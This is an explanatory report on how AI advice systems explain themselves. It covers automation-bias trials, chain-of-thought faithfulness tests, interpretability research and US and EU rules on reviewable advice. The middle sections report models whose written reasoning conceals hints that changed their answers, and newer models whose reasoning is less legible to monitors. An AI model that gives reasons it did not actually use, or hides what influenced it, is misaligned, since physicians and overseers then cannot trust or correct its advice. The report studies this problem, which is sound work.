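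### Warnings and a second machine opinion

Simple warnings have done little to help people tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally became no better at choosing when to rely on the model. In some conditions, they grew more confident after wrongly relying on it.

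According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), methods that make people think harder have a better record. Encouraging deliberation can reduce over-reliance, and questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims. But users tend to rate these methods less favourably, which gives the companies that sell the programs a reason to leave such methods out.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a different approach with 72 physicians. As in the trial in Pakistan, the physicians had received training in AI, and three of the six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and saw an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average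 of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians given this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to examine closely. It gave no medical reason to reject them, so physicians used their own knowledge to judge them. This is useful to someone with limited time, but it works only if the other models disagree with the wrong advice. The researchers had inserted the errors into one model's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three to make the same ones. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same medical literature, the light would be green for a wrong recommendation.

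## Language models: reasons in human terms that may not be the reasons used

Clancey needed many hours with specialists to put a physician's strategy into NEOMYCIN, and Swartout had to write down causes and principles before XPLAIN could justify a change of dose. Expert reasons were hard to put into a program, but once they were there, the program usually used them, at least in part, to reach its advice. A language model, by contrast, can write expert-style reasons on almost any subject without anyone supplying them, because it learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human text, including textbooks, case reports and worked solutions. Fluent reasons show only that the model has learned how such explanations usually go, not how it reached its answer.

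Many developers treat the written reasons as an explanation anyway. Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, or CoT. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of one year's research papers that built CoT into a model or its data, almost a quarter also presented it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers in the sample, 16 of 42 did so.

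### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers. The model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers picked out recurring patterns in these lists, such as one that appears when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They then worked out which patterns triggered which others.

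For 36 + 59, they found two calculations running side by side:

- **An estimate.** Patterns for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a pattern for a sum near 92.
- **A last digit.** Patterns for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a pattern for a sum ending in 5. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached that answer, the model's reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but the activity they had traced did not follow those steps.

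The mismatch is understandable, because the model learned to add by predicting the right totals and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write when they explain it. Its training did not require the explanation to match the method it uses.

The account of carrying is a reconstructed explanation. It is a good argument for 95, since anyone can check it, but a poor guide to the model's mistakes. If the estimate had come out near 87, the model would have answered 85, the closest number ending in 5. Someone who believed the stated method would blame a forgotten carry, which also gives 85, and might wrongly conclude that sums with nothing to carry were safe from this error, when a bad estimate could make any sum wrong.

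The researchers also tested whether the last-digit pattern affected the model's output. The pattern appeared in unexpected places, including a journal citation in which the model had to supply the year after a volume number. When they replaced the pattern for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was using the pattern to find the last digit.

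Sometimes the stated reason agrees with the traced one. The researchers gave the same model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a mild headache, nausea and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. Asked for one further symptom to check, the model chose disturbed vision and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Patterns linked to pre-eclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion became poor appetite, which would fit a bile duct problem instead. Pre-eclampsia was therefore at least part of the real reason. However, this was a textbook case, and the researchers did not account for many other patterns that were active.

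Nobody can do such tracing for every patient. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, describe it as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Most fidelity tests of language models therefore examine only what the model writes.

### The hint test

One way to test whether a model reports its reasons is to give it a reason and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test, designed by Chen and colleagues, on 12 reasoning-trained models that anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from a test covering 57 academic subjects and a graduate-level science test.

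1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the one in the hint, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A second model reads the written working and judges whether it relies openly on the hint.

One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor thought the wrong answer was correct, and another was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in a previous conversation. Others put the answer in a data tag labelled as the key, described it as the one an automatic grader would accept, or presented it as the result of unauthorised access. The sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which rarely changed the model's answer.

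The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the written reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, counted any match as disclosure, and sent the remaining cases to three other models for a majority vote.

| Model | Working disclosed the hint, main judge (%) | Second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
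| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81 | 72 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 95 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68 | 99 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63 | 75 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61 | 67 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | 56 | 67 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40 | 37 |

The models' written reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of the answers that the hint influenced, according to the main judge. A model's size did not predict its score well.

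The two methods disagreed most on the cases involving the professor's opinion. The second method counted 97.3 percent of them as disclosure, while the main judge counted only 53.9 percent. Evidently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge did not classify the argument as relying on the professor's opinion. A physician reading such an argument would learn that the model had seen the opinion, but not that the opinion had determined the answer.

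The models disclosed the supposed earlier conversation least often, in 35.5 percent of cases. In a hospital, a model could easily adopt one physician's tentative diagnosis from a patient's notes and then justify it by citing only the symptoms. A colleague reading both would think she had two independent opinions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's supposedly independent analysis also moved towards the diagnoses that clinicians had already entered.

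DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75 percent of the time in Young's test. Young reports that Chen and colleagues had found much lower rates, 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that the results may differ because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Comparing scores from different studies therefore can't show that models have become more open.

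Disclosure also differed greatly between the models' working, which they write out first, and the separate answer they then give the user. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the workings but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An operator who sees only the final answer could miss a reason that the model wrote in its working. Displaying the working would help, but its median length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model, which is a lot to read before deciding about a patient.

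*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling these omissions unfaithful. A large network performs a vast number of operations in parallel, so any explanation short enough to read must leave most of them out. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring to the physician, because the item missing from the explanation in the hint test is the one that changed the answer.

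The test may also be running out of influenced answers to examine. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than the company's earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which is good for users.

### When the model needs its working

A model doesn't need any working to copy an answer from a hint, so the hint test may not be a fair test of written reasoning in general. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this case and suggests thinking of the working as a scratchpad rather than a narrative of everything the model did. On a long problem the model has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and the text is a convenient place. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to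 do the task.

Jia and Mu tested part of this claim by tampering with the scratchpad. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step (by changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model then gets a wrong answer, the scratchpad probably influenced it. If it still gets the right answer, it either detected the error or did not need that step.

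With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning problems. Without the planted error, the model's accuracy on these tasks was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent respectively. On school mathematics, its working usually continued to the right answer with no mention of the false step.

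The researchers had planted different kinds of error in different tests, so they also compared results for the same kind of error. When they altered only numbers, the error led to a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of cases on multistep arithmetic from the hard set, about 16 times the rate for school mathematics.

This supports METR's view, with some limits. The three models in the study were small, and one trained specifically for reasoning followed the planted errors much less often. A weak model struggling with a problem may also be easy to mislead, which isn't quite the same as needing its written reasoning. Jia and Mu claim only that the text affects the answer. They did not test whether it describes the computation that produced the answer, and text can affect an answer without explaining how the model reached it.

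How much a model relies on its written steps depends on the kind of question as well as its difficulty. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers removed single steps from the written reasoning of four larger models on invented tasks. For three of them, this usually made little difference. But when a film review contained conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, removing a step changed the answer in 28 to 35 percent of cases. The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, depended on its steps at least 66 percent of the time on every task, even for reviews one word long. A patient's symptoms can also conflict, so written reasoning may be most informative for difficult diagnoses.

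*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), by contrast, found that unfaithful reasoning became more common as problems got harder, and more common still on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Both results can be right, because a model may rely on what it has written and still leave out something else that affected the answer, and harder problems involve more such factors.

A further difficulty for the operator is that "hard" means hard for the model. A case that puzzles a physician may be one the model can settle without writing out its reasoning. Such cases are becoming more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's reply still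 holds for problems these models can't solve without written reasoning, but those are a shrinking share of what operators will ask them.

### Would training on experts' reasoning help?

Suppose a hospital has thousands of past cases with confirmed diagnoses and wants to train a model on them. It could supply only the diagnoses, or it could also pay specialists to write out their reasoning for each case, which is much more expensive. The written reasoning might make the model more accurate, make its reasons easier for physicians to check, or lead it to actually use the reasons it gives, but evidence of one of these would not establish the others.

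On accuracy, Young cites work in mathematics by Lightman and colleagues showing that a model learns better from feedback on each step of a solution than from feedback on only the final answer. That makes sense because a wrong argument can reach a right answer by luck, and training on answers alone would reward it. A clinician could likewise correct a model that reaches the right disease from the wrong sign. But people can mark a step in algebra right or wrong with little argument, whereas MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed about whole prescriptions.

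Fidelity is harder to train. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct answers made it somewhat more likely to disclose hints, but the improvement soon levelled off. Other researchers narrowed the gap by rewarding consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Young's own results give little evidence that examples alone are enough. Four of the 12 models have listed training methods that include supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. Those four disclosed hints 65 percent of the time on average, compared with 70 percent for the other eight. The comparison is crude because the models differ in many other ways and the examples did not necessarily come from experts.

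There is also reason to expect limited gains in medicine. Ericsson and Simon's account of expertise suggests that a specialist who recognises a disease on sight can report the result but not the steps. If she were asked to write out her reasoning for a thousand such cases, she would have to construct much of it afterwards. A model trained on her text would learn to write a specialist's justifications, which could be medically sound and worth reading, but it would not learn how she recognised the disease because the text would not contain that information.

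To settle this, the hospital could train two copies of one model on the same cases, one with the specialists' reasoning and one without, and compare their diagnoses on new patients. To test whether the explanations were faithful, it would then have to alter or remove steps in each model's written reasoning, as Jia and Mu did, and plant misleading notes in the records. If the model trained on the specialists' reasoning diagnosed better, but changing its own reasoning didn't affect its diagnoses, the specialists' work would have improved the advice without making the explanations faithful.

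### Letting rules decide and a model write

Another option is to have a rule engine reach the conclusion and use the language model only to put the engine's reasons into readable English. *xpSHACL* (Publio and Labra Gayo, 2025) presents a program of this kind for checking data. Its rules are in SHACL, a standard language for stating what a database of linked facts must contain. The usual checking programs report violations in technical terms that mean little to most people who have to fix them.

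In one of their examples, a rule requires every class in a vocabulary to have a label that people can read, and the class ObservableProperty has none. After the rule engine finds the violation, another component assembles a justification tree, which for this case would look like this:

- **Conclusion:** ObservableProperty breaks the rule.
  - **Premise:** the rule requires at least one label.
  - **Observation:** ObservableProperty has 0 labels.
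  - **Inference:** 0 is less than 1, so the data break the rule.

The program then gathers background, such as any comment the rule's author left and other items with the same fault. It passes all this to a language model, which writes an explanation and suggests corrections.

The tree is a rule trace and, like MYCIN's, it assures the user that the rule exists, the data are as stated, and the conclusion follows. The language model can't change the verdict, because the engine has already reached it. If the rule's author left a comment about its purpose, the model can include it as a justification. Otherwise, the explanation must either include a guess or leave the purpose out.

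The wording has no such assurance. For ObservableProperty, the model correctly explained that the class had no label and needed one. It then suggested adding a label, marking the label's language, checking that the rule requiring labels existed, and checking that the rule included that requirement. The last two checks were unnecessary because the rule had just fired, which showed that it existed and included the requirement. A user who followed this advice would waste time and might even edit a working rule.

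Reusing the text creates another risk, because an explanation written for one item or rule may not fit another. To save time and keep its explanations consistent, xpSHACL stores each one and shows it again for any violation with the same "signature". The signature records the type of constraint, the property and the type of violation, but not the particular item or rule. In a trial on 431 public vocabularies, the program found 145,910 violations but needed the model to write only 12 explanations.

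Stored explanations bring back the faults of canned text. The model is instructed to write in general terms so that the text will fit other cases, but the sample explanation mentions ObservableProperty by name and would be wrong for another class without a label unless the name were replaced. Two rules that require different numbers of labels would also share a signature, so a user could read that one label was enough when the rule required two.

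Publio and Labra Gayo inspected a sample of the explanations and found them clear and accurate, but they have not yet tested the program with users. They propose letting people review and correct the stored text. xpSHACL also returns the structured details of each violation with the explanation. Users who can read those details can compare the explanation with them, but most of the people the explanations are meant for can't read them.

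The same arrangement would suit the two valve rules. The engine would conclude that the vessel was losing its cooling because the temperature was rising and the coolant flow was low. A language model might turn this into a fluent sentence about a failed coolant pump, since pumps are a common cause of low flow in its training text, even though the rules don't mention a pump. An operator who read only that sentence might send a technician to the wrong place. The short trace would show the operator that the program had identified low flow but not its cause.

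### Reading reasons from internal activity

If a model's own account can't be relied on, researchers can try to read its reasons from its activations. The tracing of 36 + 59 was an early success, but it took experts a great deal of work to interpret the patterns. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had a language model do the interpreting. Their method uses two copies of the model under study:

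1. The first copy receives a list of activations, h, and writes a description of it in English.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list. Call its attempt ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. The reconstruction serves as a substitute. If the second copy can recover the numbers from the English, the English must have carried much of their information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score this as

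1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean),

so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two copies first practised on summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken small cues in the question as signs that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

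They also tested whether a description was related to what the model did next. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house".

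The main weakness of these descriptions is invented detail. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king whom the passage never names. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words is more likely to be true. This level of accuracy is good enough for a researcher looking for ideas to test by other means, but it would be dangerous for a physician, who might read that the model had relied on a drug the patient never took. She could check the notes for the drug, but she would have no comparable way to check a claim about how much weight the model gave to a symptom the patient did have.

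Other tools give shorter readings, such as a list of the concepts a model represents partway through its work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for producing such lists. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results used in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present the work as an informal progress report.

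In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining a model's mechanisms to work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's activity into text is working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, their users are mostly researchers, who can run another experiment when a description looks doubtful, whereas an operator with a patient waiting cannot.

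## Laws that require advice a person can review

Laws in the United States and the European Union influence what an advice program shows its user. Congress has exempted some medical software from regulation if a professional can review the basis of its recommendations. In the EU, people can demand an explanation of certain automated decisions about them, and from December 2027 designers of many AI systems will have to provide for human oversight.

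### The American exemption for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software for advising health professionals from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
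2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

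Software has to meet all four criteria. The first excludes any program that analyzes chest X-rays, however well it explains its advice, but a program that works from a radiologist's written report can qualify.

The FDA published guidance interpreting the criteria in 2022. The law firm Covington reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that critics argued the guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency revised it on 6 January 2026, and the law firm Cooley called the changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency issued a version with a minor correction on 29 January.

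That version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends four kinds of information for meeting the fourth criterion:

- the software's purpose, and the professionals and patients it is for;
- the facts it needs about the patient, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
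- the relevant facts about the particular patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record.

The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching facts in the record to criteria in a guideline. These are recommendations, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its advice. Software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin, a form of digitalis, can qualify, but software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote can't, partly because that decision is urgent. In another FDA example, which resembles MYCIN's task, software recommends a single antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.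 The FDA normally expects software to offer several options, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably still have failed because the disease needs urgent treatment.

### Two ranked lists of treatments

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the physician can review. Both programs use the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, and they rank approved treatments by the outcomes in those studies. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs qualifies for the exemption, but the one that ranks treatments for depression does not.

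| What the physician receives | Chemotherapy program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | yes | yes |
| The facts taken from the patient's record | yes | yes |
| Full reports of the studies | yes | no |
| The studies that best match this patient | yes | no |
| Warnings from the official drug labels | yes | no |

A physician with an 80-year-old cancer patient could open the best-matching studies and find that they enrolled nobody over 70, which would give her a reason to doubt the top drug on the list. The label warnings are what Toulmin called rebuttals, since they describe circumstances in which a drug is a bad choice. The depression program would show her which facts it had used, but not whether the evidence applied to her patient.

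This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the reader. In both examples, the FDA assumes that the physician has the time and training to assess the studies. It also advises developers to put the most important information first so that they don't overload her. But in the trial of CORA, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a cited passage only seemed to support a wrong one.

The exemption also doesn't require anyone to make advice reviewable. The maker of the depression program could add the missing studies and warnings, or leave the program as it is and follow the rules for devices, which can include FDA clearance before sale. A maker that qualifies for the exemption avoids that process, so the FDA has one less chance to ask how physicians perform when the program is wrong.

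### A refusal over ten euros a month

The most important European Union ruling on explanation concerns a customer identified in court papers as CK. An Austrian mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them.

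The data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information, and the agency went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had not told CK enough. The agency had disclosed little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". When CK tried to have the judgment enforced, the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already done its duty.

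CK then sued the city. The court in Vienna noticed that the agency had provided little information and that what it had provided seemed false. It showed CK to have very good credit, yet the assessment had led to a refusal. An expert advised the court that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

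When the Vienna court asked for guidance, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand either. The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

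The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency awards points for age and address, and a company refuses anyone with fewer than 50. A customer receives 25 points for her age and 20 for her address, a total of 45. The agency could tell her that an address in the next district, worth 28 points, would have brought her to 53. She can then have the record corrected if she has moved there, or otherwise argue that a district is weak evidence about whether she pays her bills.

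This kind of explanation can be faithful without listing any steps, because it accurately describes how the system responds to a change. But it doesn't explain why the next district deserves more points. The agency can also choose what to mention. If being ten years older would also have added eight points, the agency could truthfully mention only age, and the customer wouldn't think to question the address.

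The words "actually applied" require fidelity, so a persuasive argument for refusing CK, built afterwards from facts the agency had not used, would not meet the standard. Checking fidelity is harder, and the expert had wanted CK to have the formula and the other scores for this purpose. If an agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must now give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally ruled out access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court does not settle the dispute itself, so the court in Vienna had to apply the ruling to CK's case.

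### Three articles of the AI Act

The GDPR right belongs to the person affected by a decision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also deals with the people who use a system's advice. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The second is certain AI systems that are themselves products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or are safety components of those products.

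**Article 13** requires a system's provider, usually its maker, to design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret and properly use its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps explain its output.

**Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

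**Article 86** gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Stanciu (2025) explains in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a person made the decision with the system's help. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. A patient whose physician followed the advice of diagnostic software will therefore usually have no claim under Article 86.

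In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a professional is able to review its advice. In Europe, human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act*. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that apply to high-risk uses.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the sections containing Articles 13 and 14 but did not change the wording of those articles or of Article 86. The preamble in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

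| | Uses listed in Annex III | Products covered by Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanation of decisions | 2 August 2026 on paper | does not apply |

Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so it kept the general starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change that date. It is doubtful that anyone can use the right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the listed uses as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that its credit-scoring system is not legally high-risk until then. A customer could reply that legislators named the sections they wanted to postpone and did not name Article 86.

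The bank has the stronger argument because of another provision. When the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A company that first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. This exception also appears to apply to Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

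The Commission can also limit Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices and some other products where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify the cases. The rules apply beyond machine learning, since the amendment lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that independent assessors may have to examine.

### Method, reasons and the means to disagree

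The rules differ in who receives an explanation and what that person can do with it:

| Rule | Who receives it | Account of the method | Reasons in one case | Means to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, as the FDA interprets it | Health professional | Method, data and validation | Patient's facts and the basis of the recommendation | The professional makes the decision |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Person affected | Procedure and principles applied | How that person's data led to the result | Human intervention and a right to contest |
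| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Purpose, accuracy and limits | Help with interpreting output | None of its own |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Abilities and limits | Help with interpreting output | Power to override or stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role | Main elements of the decision | None of its own |

The American criterion and Article 14 matter most to an operator, and their strengths are complementary. The FDA describes in detail what a physician should be able to read about a recommendation, but the criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to reject advice but is much less specific about the reasons the overseer should receive. An operator who can stop a system but has no basis for deciding whether to do so is in the double bind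 that Woods described.

None of these rules expressly requires evidence that users detect errors. The FDA comes closest, saying that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test could show that physicians find and understand the information without showing that they reject wrong advice. The FDA also links automation bias closely to urgency, though the radiologists who worked with GPT-4 accepted some wrong diagnoses even with no time limit.

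Under Article 14, a provider must enable overseers to detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. A regulator could reasonably ask for proof that this works, but the article sets no test or minimum detection rate. The 2026 amendment softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must support their employees' understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

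The unfinished European standards could fill this gap by having makers give trained users a mix of sound and deliberately faulty advice, then report how often the users rejected each kind.
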